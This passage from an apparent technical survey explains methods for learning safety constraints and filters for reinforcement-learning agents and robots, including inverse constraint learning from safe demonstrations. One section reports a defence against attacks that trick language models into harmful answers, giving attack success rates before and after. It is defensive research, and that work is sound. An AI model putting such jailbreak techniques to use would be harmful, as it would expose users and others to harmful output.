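where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none is safe enough, it takes the least risky.

The discount factor $\gamma$ limits how many steps before a failure SQRL can block an action. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.7 and SQRL blocks actions that the critic values above 0.1. If an action is certain to lead to failure in six steps, its value is $0.7^6\approx 0.12$, so SQRL blocks it. If the failure is seven steps away, the value is 0.08 and SQRL allows the action. Six steps may be enough for a robot to avoid dropping an object, but not for a vehicle that needs twenty steps to stop.

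The critic's estimates also depend on the policy that chooses the later actions. An error-prone policy often fails even after a cautious action, so a critic trained on its runs would rate cautious actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs of a policy whose actions the critic already restricts.

SQRL first trains on an easier task where failures are acceptable, then uses the critic to restrain the agent while it learns a harder one. In simulation, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell around 5 per cent of the time while learning the new speed, about a third as often as an agent without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the restrained agent fell into the lava 1 per cent of the time. A robot hand learning to turn a cube further than before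 dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, although the agent without a critic performed the task better.

These experiments test transfer between tasks, because the target speed and rotation are part of the reward. But the new tasks are close to the old ones, and the same event counts as failure in both. The safety guarantee assumes that the critic is perfect and that its training data covered every state and action the agent later encounters, but a robot learning to move faster is likely to reach states that slow walking never produced.

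SQRL also needed far more than a few demonstrations. The walking robot trained for 500,000 steps before it attempted the new speed, which took at least 1,000 runs of at most 500 steps each. The hand trained for a million steps, which took at least 10,000 runs of at most 100 steps each.

*Recovery RL* (2020) learns from existing recordings where violations happen, which reduces the need for new failures. When a violation becomes likely during the new task, a separate recovery policy takes over and guides the agent back to safety. The method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times better on a physical robot.

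### Limiting how fast danger approaches

A control barrier function gives each state a number $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. It also restricts how fast that number may fall. If an action takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ in a time $\Delta t$, the action is acceptable when

$$\frac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t}+\alpha\,h(s)\ge 0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant in the simplest version. Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from an obstacle in metres and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. At 2 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.2 metres it may approach at only 0.1, and at the obstacle it may not approach at all. This works for a robot that can stop instantly. For one with momentum, $h$ must also depend on speed, because some states are already lost before the collision.

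Engineers usually derive $h$ by hand. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method that learns $h$ from human demonstrations. So that nobody has to demonstrate an injury, a person demonstrates "near-dangerous" states, for example by moving an arm towards a stationary robot until the distance feels too small. If these states surround the dangerous ones, the robot cannot reach danger without passing through them.

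A neural network learns to give safe states a positive $h$ and near-dangerous states a negative one. During a run, SECURE samples actions from the robot's policy, predicts where each would lead, and discards those that would make $h$ fall too fast. It averages the remaining actions so that the result still serves the task, then checks whether the average is safe. If it isn't, which can happen when the safe actions pass an obstacle on both sides, SECURE uses the safe action closest to the average. If too few actions are safe, it widens the search.

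The table compares SECURE with AIRL, an imitation-learning method that has no such check. The second column gives the number of safe states used for training. Training also used an equal number of near-dangerous states.

| Task | Safe states | Dangerous cases, AIRL → SECURE | Success, AIRL → SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among 16 moving cars (simulated) | 1,024 | 75.4% → 4.2% | 46.8% → 49.2% |
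| Pushing a tall block without toppling it (simulated) | 1,476 | 31.3% → 0% | 52.9% → 96.6% |
| Cutting food near a person's arm (real robot, 10 runs) | 450 | 100% → 0% | 80% → 90% |

In the driving task, SECURE still worked with 1 per cent of the data, or about ten safe and ten unsafe states. In the pushing task, performance dropped when only 10 per cent remained. Yang and colleagues also report strong results with up to half of the labels wrong. This is hard to interpret, because randomly flipping half the labels in a balanced dataset leaves no information about which states are safe. Perhaps the flips were not random, or parts of these tasks depend little on the labels.

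Twelve people then taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for books beside it. Each spent less than an hour giving demonstrations, including examples of cup angles and arm positions they considered unsafe. Ratings were highest when the task policy was trained on everyone's demonstrations and the barrier function on the participant's own, though the differences were not statistically significant. One participant found that the shared barrier function made the robot avoid an arm that was still far away. Sharing only the task policy makes sense if people agree on how to serve coffee but disagree about how close a robot should come.

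SECURE needs a model of the robot's dynamics to predict the result of each action. Its training also does not check whether every state with a positive $h$ has an action that satisfies the rate condition. The method looks for such an action only once the robot has reached the state.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* removes the need for unsafe examples. Its algorithm starts with safe expert runs, a model of the dynamics and a reference controller that performs the task without accounting for safety. It simulates this controller, compares the states the controller visits with the expert's, and learns a constraint that marks the states the expert avoided. It then filters the controller with that constraint and repeats the comparison. Finally, it uses the constraint to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe and trains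 a barrier function on those labels.

With 100 expert runs of a simulated car, this barrier function led to collisions in 1.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for one trained on the true labels. For a simulated quadrotor with 60 expert runs, the rates were 17.1 and 1.5 per cent. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that speeds up training; removing the shortcut lowered the 17.1 per cent rate to 9.3 per cent. The results are also sensitive to the threshold that separates safe from unsafe labels. In a test with a single round obstacle, the experts stayed fairly close to it, and the method wrongly marked the empty space further away as unsafe.

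### Choosing the constraint at run time

All of these filters enforce a constraint that was fixed during training. *AnySafe* instead lets the user specify the constraint with an image of an outcome to avoid. It trains its filter inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will record after each action. During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a random image from the recordings, treats it as the failure, and learns to avoid it. The user can then change the constraint by providing a new image, without retraining the filter.

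In a simulated driving task, the flexible filter performed nearly as well as a filter trained for a single constraint. Its balanced accuracy at identifying states from which failure was unavoidable was 0.94 across 50 different constraints, while the single-constraint filter scored 0.97 on its own constraint. From states where the car could still be kept safe, the flexible filter did so in 92 per cent of cases and the single-constraint filter in 91 per cent. The flexible filter's balanced accuracy fell to 0.76 when it compared images using the world model's raw measure of similarity instead of one trained for the purpose.

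The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm that a person controlled to sweep small objects across a table. They replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden areas, and the objects came closer to these areas than the chosen threshold less than 2 per cent of the time. The filter also recognised a forbidden area between two others that three separately trained filters all missed.

AnySafe can protect any task on the same table, because it checks actions without knowing their purpose. But the user has to say what is unsafe each time, so the experiment does not show that a constraint learned on one task applies to another. The filter also works only with images like those in the world model's training data. That data included 1,300 recorded runs, and learning the similarity measure required labeled object positions in 300 runs.

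A user can also state the constraint in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* reports that a filter given such constraints reduced violations in simulated tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, and transferred partially to constraints that were not in the training data. *CrossSafe* (2026) shares one filter among different robots. It tested the filter on each of five robots after training it on the other four, using the same five tasks. The collision rate on the unfamiliar robot fell by 14.3 percentage points on average, but for one of the five it rose from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent.

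### Limits inside a language model

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the same geometry to text. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. The method learns linear limits on features of this state from texts labelled only as safe or unsafe. As in CERES, a safe text should satisfy every limit and an unsafe one should break at least one. If the state breaks a limit before the model writes the next word, the method moves it towards the nearest state that satisfies every limit, and the model then continues writing.

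They tested this against nine ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers, using examples from three of them for training. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. But the corrected models, especially Ministral, sometimes wrote incoherent text under attack, so some attacks may have failed only because the answer made no sense.

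An ordinary neural network classified the texts at least as accurately as the linear limits, but correcting the models with it gave a weaker defence. Detecting danger accurately is therefore not always enough to find the nearest safe alternative. A follow-up paper, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026), found that two limits were enough for 12 of 14 categories of harm on a newer model, with suitably chosen features. It tested only classification, so it is unknown whether two limits would also be enough to correct the model's answers.

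### What the agent learns when a filter steps in

Ending the run, as DEFENDER does, can discourage whatever triggered the filter, but the agent gets no practice at getting out of trouble.

Blocking a single action lets the run continue. The agent tries another action and observes its reward, but it learns nothing about the blocked action unless something else discourages that action. SQRL therefore adds a penalty when the policy favours actions that the critic estimates to be too risky, which teaches the agent to propose safe ones. When every available action is risky, SQRL's fallback usually steadies the robot, but it then earns little reward for the rest of the run.

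Correction stays closest to the action the agent proposed, but it can keep the agent from learning that the action was unsafe. In the earlier example, the robot proposes $(5,5)$ and moves by $(2,1)$. CERES credits the reward for that move to the proposal $(5,5)$, because its learning algorithm needs the action that the policy chose. A proposal of $(8,9)$ would also become $(2,1)$ and earn the same reward. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer the safe move, and without the filter it could drive into the hole.

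Two recent methods allow this dependence and keep the filter after training. *FAITH* (2026) trains the task policy through the filter, with no safety term in the reward. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the task policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections because they interfere with the task. An agent that must eventually work without a filter needs a direct penalty for being corrected, like the one in *Safety Filtering While Training*.

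Another option is to train the filter after the agent has learned the task. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that learns in about four hours to make small adjustments to a finished policy's actions. Training the filter this late means it can't disrupt the agent's learning of the task, but it also can't prevent failures during that learning.

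A filter that works well prevents the unsafe actions that it would otherwise learn from. During pre-training, SQRL chooses actions just below its risk threshold so that its critic keeps getting training data on borderline cases. CERES can leave some actions uncorrected while its limits are still inaccurate. FAITH keeps training its filter on old records of unsafe and borderline behaviour, so that the filter can still detect dangers that the agent has learned to avoid.

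## Inferring the constraint when every demonstration is safe

A company may have recordings only of careful driving and be unwilling to record unsafe driving. The drivers' choices still give evidence about what is unsafe. If they wanted to arrive quickly but always took the longer of two roads, the shorter one was probably off limits. Liu and colleagues explain that methods in this field assume the reward is known because otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint would fit the same demonstrations.

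### Forbidding one cell at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that the expert usually, but not always, chooses a route with a high reward. If $C$ is the set of forbidden cells and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a route $\tau$ that avoids them, then

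$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoiding }C}e^{R(\tau')}.$$

A route that enters $C$ has probability zero. Forbidding a cell removes the routes through it from the sum $Z$, which makes every remaining route more probable. The best cell to forbid is therefore the one whose routes have the most total probability, among the cells that no demonstration enters.

Suppose a robot crosses a three-by-three grid from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column. It can move right, up or down but cannot revisit a cell, so it has nine possible routes. One goes straight through the centre in 2 steps, six take 4 steps, and two take 6. If each extra step makes a route half as likely, the weights $e^{R}$ for these three lengths are proportional to 16, 4 and 1, and the scaled weights of all nine routes add up to $16+6\times4+2\times1=42$. The expert's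 one demonstration goes around the centre along the top row in 4 steps, so its probability is 4/42.

| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Total weight | Probability of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 42 | 0.10 |
| Bottom middle | 4 | 28 | 0.14 |
| Centre | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Centre and any bottom cell | 1 | 4 | 1.00 |

The algorithm forbids the centre first, which leaves two equally long routes, one along the top and one along the bottom. Forbidding any cell in the bottom row would then raise the demonstration's probability to 1, even though the expert may not have objected to the bottom route.

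Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when no addition would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrated routes and the predicted ones by more than a threshold. In this example, forbidding the centre reduces the divergence by 1.66, and forbidding a bottom cell reduces it by another 0.69. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1 that they used, so both constraints would be added. The divergence depends on each route's share of the demonstrations, so a single run along the top gives the same divergence as a hundred identical ones.

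Given 100 demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, because the agent would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted routes matched the demonstrated ones closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

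In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and also forbade three squares outside the obstacle.

### The neural version

Checking cells one at a time is impractical for a robot whose state is a long list of continuous numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of forbidden cells with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted steps and near 0 for forbidden ones. Their method, ICRL, alternates between training an agent under the current constraint and updating the network with the gradient

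$$\nabla_\theta L=\underset{\text{expert's runs}}{\text{average}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\underset{\text{agent's runs}}{\text{average}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs over a run $\tau$. The first term raises the output for the expert's steps, and the second lowers it for the agent's. The two effects roughly cancel for steps that the expert and the agent take equally often.

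On the small grid, the agent at first goes mostly through the centre, so the network learns to forbid the centre. The agent then splits its runs between the top and bottom rows, while the expert's only run is along the top. The gradient therefore lowers the network's output for the bottom row, even though that row is safe.

Both methods tend to forbid too much, because removing a route that the demonstrations don't use never makes the routes they do use less likely. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search always ends by forbidding every state and action absent from the demonstrations. They avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the network's outputs fall below 1, which favours forbidding as little as possible.

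A penalty of this kind sets how much a prohibition must improve the fit before the learner includes it. Suppose that on the grid, the learner maximizes the demonstration's log probability minus a fixed penalty for each forbidden cell. With a penalty between 0.69 and 1.66, it forbids only the centre. Below 0.69 it also forbids a bottom cell, and above 1.66 it forbids nothing. No single penalty is right in every case, because forbidding a dangerous cell that offers only a small shortcut improves the fit no more than forbidding a harmless cell that the expert happened to avoid.

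Anwar and colleagues tested ICRL on two simulated robots that move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint was a boundary three units behind the starting area, and the agents learned not to cross it while earning about as much reward as the expert. The constraint learned with one of these robots, the four-legged Ant, also worked for an Ant with two disabled legs and for a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle. The circling robot tested transfer to both a different body and a different task.

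However, the boundary was a straight line on a single coordinate. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, report that methods of this type do relatively poorly on curved or irregular boundaries. They also report that, during training, the two terms of the gradient oppose each other where the agent and the expert visit the same states. This slows learning and can lead the network to mark states from the expert's own runs as unsafe.

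### Generating unsafe trajectories

An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), compares trajectories by the quantity the expert is trying to minimise, such as distance or time, instead of using probabilities. If a demonstration is the best permitted way to do a task, then any way that achieves a lower value must break a constraint. On the small grid, only the straight route is shorter than the expert's. Its start and goal are known to be safe, so the centre must be forbidden. The bottom route is no shorter than the top one, so this method doesn't show whether it is safe.

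Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find trajectories for a continuously moving robot that score better on the task's objective than the demonstration. The algorithm treats a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space and starts from the demonstration. It picks a random direction, works out how far it can go while the trajectory stays physically possible and still scores better, and jumps to a random point within that range. Repeating this produces a varied set of trajectories that the expert could have followed but did not, and the robot never has to carry them out.

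The algorithm then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The values must satisfy

$$\sum_{z\in\text{safe run}}O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\in\text{unsafe run}}O(z)\ge1 .$$

A cell is certainly unsafe if it is unsafe in every consistent solution. Changing only one point of a demonstration makes the result more precise, because any violation must then be at that point.

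Chou and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region to measure how much the generated trajectories help. At first, each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there are about 33.6 million possible unsafe regions.

| Demonstrations | Regions consistent with the safe runs alone | After adding generated unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
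| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could narrow the last three possibilities to one, because two cells remained uncertain and every shorter route through one also passed through the other, as with the two suspect cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove that safe demonstrations can show a state to be unsafe only if it lies within one step of the unsafe region's edge. A route that goes deeper must also pass through states near the edge, so the violation could have happened there instead. How much a demonstration reveals also depends on the expert's objective. If the expert is minimising distance, a straight stretch reveals nothing about which states are unsafe, because no shorter path exists between its ends.

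Choosing the right feature to measure can greatly reduce the data needed. In one experiment, a robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip on steep slopes. Chou and colleagues described each point by its slope instead of its position, and the algorithm recovered the slope limit exactly from a single demonstration. Such a limit would also apply on a different hill, unlike a map of forbidden positions. However, this approach required knowing beforehand that slope was the relevant feature.

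The method also needs a model of the robot's dynamics and works poorly when a constraint depends on many variables, because the number of cells grows too quickly. A less skilled expert provides less information. If the expert's cost may be up to 10 per cent above the best possible, only trajectories with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1.1 are certain to be unsafe.

### Picking out the unsafe points

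Peng and Billard also assume that a trajectory that earns more reward than the demonstrations is probably unsafe, but they find such trajectories with a trained agent, so their method doesn't need a model of the dynamics. They treat the task as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the learner has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Every demonstrated state is a positive example, meaning a safe one. The agent's states are unlabelled because even a trajectory that violates the constraint passes through many safe states.

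The method first discards any run that does not earn clearly more than a demonstration with the same starting point. It then scores each remaining state by its average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states:

$$S(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s'\in\text{nearest }k}d(s,s').$$

States with a score above a threshold count as reliably unsafe. A neural network learns to separate them from the demonstrated states, the agent trains again under the new constraint, and the cycle repeats. The method never labels demonstrated states as unsafe, which removes the conflict that Peng and Billard found in the gradient method.

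The threshold has a physical meaning when all the measurements have the same unit. For a robot arm that must reach past some cups, a threshold of 10 centimetres means assuming that the demonstrations stayed roughly that far from the forbidden area. A lower threshold makes the constraint more cautious, and a threshold of zero forbids almost everything the expert did not do. The method also adds the state from each run that is closest to the points already selected, because a gap would otherwise remain between the demonstrations and the unsafe points.

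Distance from the demonstrations is still an imperfect sign of danger. Suppose an expert walks around a building, while the agent takes a shortcut through an open courtyard and then a room marked "no entry". The courtyard and the room may be equally far from the expert's path, so the method could forbid both, even though only the room is off limits.

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) presents a related method that uses a classifier instead of a distance score. It trains the classifier to separate the expert's states from the agent's, then shifts the cut-off between safe and unsafe because some of the agent's states are also safe. Peng and Billard warn that such corrections typically require the expert and the agent to visit safe states in similar proportions, which may not be true in practice.

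### Whether there are enough demonstrations

These methods return a constraint however little data they receive, so a user also needs to know how far to trust it. On the small grid, if only the centre is forbidden, the expert should choose the top and bottom rows equally often, so one run along the top is almost no evidence about whether the bottom is safe. With five runs, the probability that at least one goes along the bottom and shows it to be safe is 31/32, or about 97 per cent. This assumes that the expert doesn't always take the same route out of habit.

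In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the user chooses a confidence level, and the method looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability, according to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026). The user can then find out whether the demonstrations suffice for that level or more are needed.

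Forbidding everything the expert did not do is an easy way to make the constraint strict enough, because it is at least as strict as any constraint the expert obeyed. But it leaves the agent little to do except copy the expert. More demonstrations show that more behaviour is safe, so the constraint can allow the agent to do more while remaining strict enough.

### Forty human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, does not produce a constraint. It makes the agent cautious by changing its estimates of future reward. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In effect, the agent then trains on

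$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

In a state that closely resembles the demonstrations, with $\phi=0.9$, the agent gets 90 per cent of the task reward and a penalty of only 0.01. In an unfamiliar state with $\phi=0.1$, it gets 10 per cent of the reward and a penalty of about 2.1. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state above a matching state from the demonstrations. An agent that strays can still do better by returning to familiar states.

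For each of four simulated tasks, a person controlled the robot from a keyboard to record 40 violation-free demonstrations. The table gives each method's average reward, then its average cost. VICRL is a version of ICRL that learns a probability distribution over constraints. SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward, and plain SAC has no constraint.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Plain SAC | Human |
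|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 5.3; 34.2 | 21.9; 63.0 | 7.2; 44.8 | 27.5; 49.2 | 11.4; 0 |
| Point-Circle2 | 27.1; 29.3 | 26.3; 5.5 | 11.9; 34.0 | 58.8; 392.2 | 24.3; 0 |
| Car-Button1 | −3.8; 70.1 | −14.1; 34.7 | 0.1; 98.2 | 19.5; 299.3 | 14.1; 0 |
| Car-Push2 | −0.6; 57.2 | −9.1; 55.8 | 0.8; 88.0 | 1.5; 245.4 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than plain SAC on every task, by 30 to 93 per cent. VICRL, which infers a constraint, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces violations compared with such methods. On two of those three tasks, VICRL earned much less reward. The human did better than SafeQIL on both reward and cost on three tasks, so 40 demonstrations were far from enough for it to match the person.

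The human demonstrator's rewards also show how easily the basic inference can fail. Inferring a constraint depends on finding behaviour that gets more reward than the demonstrations, but on Car-Push2 the person got five times as much reward as the unconstrained agent. On Point-Goal1 the unconstrained agent got more than twice as much reward as the person, though some of that difference may be due to the person's limited skill at the keyboard rather than obedience to a rule.

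Adding demonstrations generally made the methods worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros tried up to 320 per task on Point-Goal1 and Car-Push2. They suggest that the person's driving style changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. With 320 demonstrations on Point-Goal1, SafeQIL's results varied so much that its cost at one standard deviation above the average was slightly higher than plain SAC's.

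### Counterfactuals from a learned model

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data*, Zhang and colleagues return to the idea of generating better-paid trajectories, but with a dynamics model learned from the safe demonstrations. Their method, CF-KKT, takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random changes to the actions and predicts the result. It then replays the expert's original actions through the same model and compares the two using

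$$J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H V(s_H).$$

The last term estimates the reward still to come from the final state. Without it, a car that sped into a dead end could look better than the expert because it covered more ground in the first few seconds. If the altered stretch has a higher $J$, the method treats it as unsafe and trains the constraint to give it a high average value. As with labels on whole runs, this can mark harmless steps as unsafe, although Zhang and colleagues report that many states in the selected stretches did violate the constraint.

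They prove that a stretch with a higher $J$ must contain a violation if the expert is perfectly optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. These conditions will rarely hold in practice. The model is also least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the method uses it to find unsafe behaviour.

The other half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. If an expert could get more reward by moving slightly closer to a wall but does not, the conditions imply that the expert is already at the limit set by the constraint. CF-KKT trains the constraint to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions at each step.

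Zhang and colleagues compared the learned unsafe region with the true one in four simulated mazes, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, which also used recordings that could contain violations. For this comparison they labelled the highest-scoring 15 per cent of each map as unsafe, so it tests whether a method can locate the unsafe region but not whether it can estimate the region's size.

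The experiments also used five simulated robot tasks with 50,000 expert steps, equivalent to 50 full-length runs. ICSDICE received another 200,000 steps from worse policies. CF-KKT reduced violations on all five tasks, by 35 to 97 per cent. On one task with a hidden boundary, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in every 1,000, and the agent's reward rose slightly. The constraint was learned from safe data alone, but the agents were then trained on recordings filtered to remove the steps it classified as unsafe. Before filtering, those recordings probably included the unsafe data, since there would otherwise have been little to remove.

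Far less data can be enough when the form of the constraint is known. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version of their method to estimate only the position of a boundary from a single demonstration. For the HalfCheetah robot, the estimate was −2.98 and the true value was −3. The estimate for a four-legged robot with the same boundary was less accurate, at −2.05, apparently because that demonstration was further from optimal.

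### Is a separate constraint worth the trouble?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) involves three nested problems. The outermost adjusts the cost function, the next finds the right Lagrange multiplier for that cost, and the innermost trains an agent on the resulting reward. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that this can be harder than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and needs only two levels.

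For a broad class of constraints, inferring the constraint from safe demonstrations is equivalent to learning a penalty to subtract from the reward. The agent trains on $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost function and $\lambda$ is its weight, so only the product $\lambda c$ affects the agent's behaviour. If the learner may choose any non-negative cost function, it can learn that product directly and drop the separate search for $\lambda$. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a web post about this approach, reports that with some practical changes it did as well as or better than methods that solve the full constrained problem on simulated robots.

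The main reply is that a penalty learned on one task may be too small for the next, as in the gridworlds of Yue and colleagues. A user could keep the learned penalty and search for a new multiplier on each task, much as Kim and colleagues rescale their cost function. This search would bring back the third level, but only after the penalty has been learned.

Anwar and colleagues found a different problem when they compared ICRL with a method that added a learned term, $\log\zeta$, to the known reward, with $\zeta$ trained as an imitation classifier. This method matched ICRL on the original tasks. On the two new robots, it committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent trained without a constraint. The learned term was apparently too restrictive, and a new multiplier would not fix that. The experiment predates Hugessen and colleagues' proposal by four years and did not include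 their changes, so it is only indirect evidence against their method.

The simpler method therefore seems the better starting point for a single task. If the constraint must transfer to other tasks, the evidence favours learning it separately, but that evidence comes from experiments with small grids and one straight boundary.

### What a few unsafe examples would add

On the small grid, a single run labelled unsafe that passes through the centre would prove that the centre is forbidden, because the run's other two cells are known to be safe. The learner could conclude this without knowing the reward or assuming that the expert was good at the task. With the label, the learner no longer has to infer a rule from a detour, so a clumsy or slow expert does less harm.

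Unsafe examples can also reveal dangers that the experts had no reason to go near. A robot that clears a table has no reason to reach across a hot stove, so its demonstrations look the same whether or not reaching across is allowed. If the next task is to fetch a pan from behind the stove, a constraint learned from those demonstrations may not stop the robot from reaching across. Safe demonstrations of other tasks can reveal some of these dangers, because each task makes different shortcuts attractive. One unsafe run in which the robot reaches across the stove would show that this is dangerous, if the rest of the run was known to be harmless.

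Unsafe examples remove the need for a known reward and a near-optimal expert only for the constraints they cover. If a household robot has one recording of a burn and none of a broken plate, it still has to infer the rule about plates from what careful people chose not to do, which requires both.

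## Learning one constraint from several tasks

A demonstration of one task shows what the expert avoided, but not whether it was forbidden. Demonstrations of other tasks help settle this, because different places are useful for different goals. If experts avoid a place whatever their goal, it is more likely to be forbidden than just unhelpful.

Suppose one cell in ten on a large grid is forbidden, and an expert with a randomly chosen goal has a 30 per cent chance of crossing any harmless cell. The table shows how the evidence that a cell is forbidden grows as more experts complete their tasks without crossing it.

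| Tasks in which nobody enters the cell | Chance of this if the cell is harmless | Probability that the cell is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

This works only if the goals vary. If a cook prepares ten recipes at the same counter and never visits the pantry, the ten demonstrations tell us hardly more about whether the pantry is off limits than one would.

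A second task can also show that a suspected place is safe. On the three-by-three grid, the expert went from the middle left to the middle right along the top row, which left it unclear whether the bottom row was safe. If another expert starts from the same cell and reaches the bottom right corner along the bottom row, that row must be safe. The evidence that the centre is unsafe still comes from the first task, because the centre was a shortcut only to the first goal.

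### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, multi-task inverse constraint learning. The learner has expert runs from $K$ tasks and knows each task's reward $r^k$. The dynamics and the constraint are the same in every task. The algorithm treats learning as a game in which one side controls a policy $\pi^k$ for each task and the other side chooses a single cost function $c$ for all of them:

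$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_E^k$ is the expert's policy for task $k$, and $J(\pi,f)$ is the average total of $f$ over a run. Each policy is trained to get more reward than the expert without incurring cost. The constraint player looks for a cost function that makes the policies' costs as high as possible relative to the experts', so it assigns high costs to high-reward behaviour that the experts never showed.

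The algorithm first discards every candidate cost function that any of the experts would violate. It then trains one policy per task under the current cost function, with a budget of zero, and picks a new cost function that best separates the policies from the experts. It uses the policies from all rounds so far, because with only the latest ones it could forbid the centre and then drop the prohibition once the agent stopped going there. After a set number of rounds, it returns the cost function that does best on validation data.

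In practice, Kim and colleagues use a neural network with an output between 0 and 1. They assign the label 1 to states the agent visits and −1 to states the experts visit, and train the network to predict these labels. A state that both visit ends up with a value near the average of its labels, or 0 if that average is negative.

The small grid shows how pooling the tasks affects this average. Once the algorithm has forbidden the centre, the agent splits its runs in the first task evenly between the top and bottom rows. In the second task it always takes the bottom row, as the expert does.

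| Data used | Agent's visits to bottom middle, per run | Expert's visits | Network's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both tasks | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the constraint learned from the first task alone forbids the bottom row, while the one learned from both tasks allows it. The centre stays at 1 in both cases because the agent went there in the first round and no expert did.

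*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* learns its filter from safe runs and takes its constraint-learning step from this game.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give two answers for how many experts the learner needs, depending on its goal. The harder goal is to recover the true cost function everywhere, which takes as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs. The budget's boundary is flat in the space of occupancy measures, which has one dimension for each state-action pair. Fixing that boundary takes as many independent points as there are dimensions, just as two points fix a line in a plane, and each expert supplies one point. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves per cell therefore requires 400 experts.

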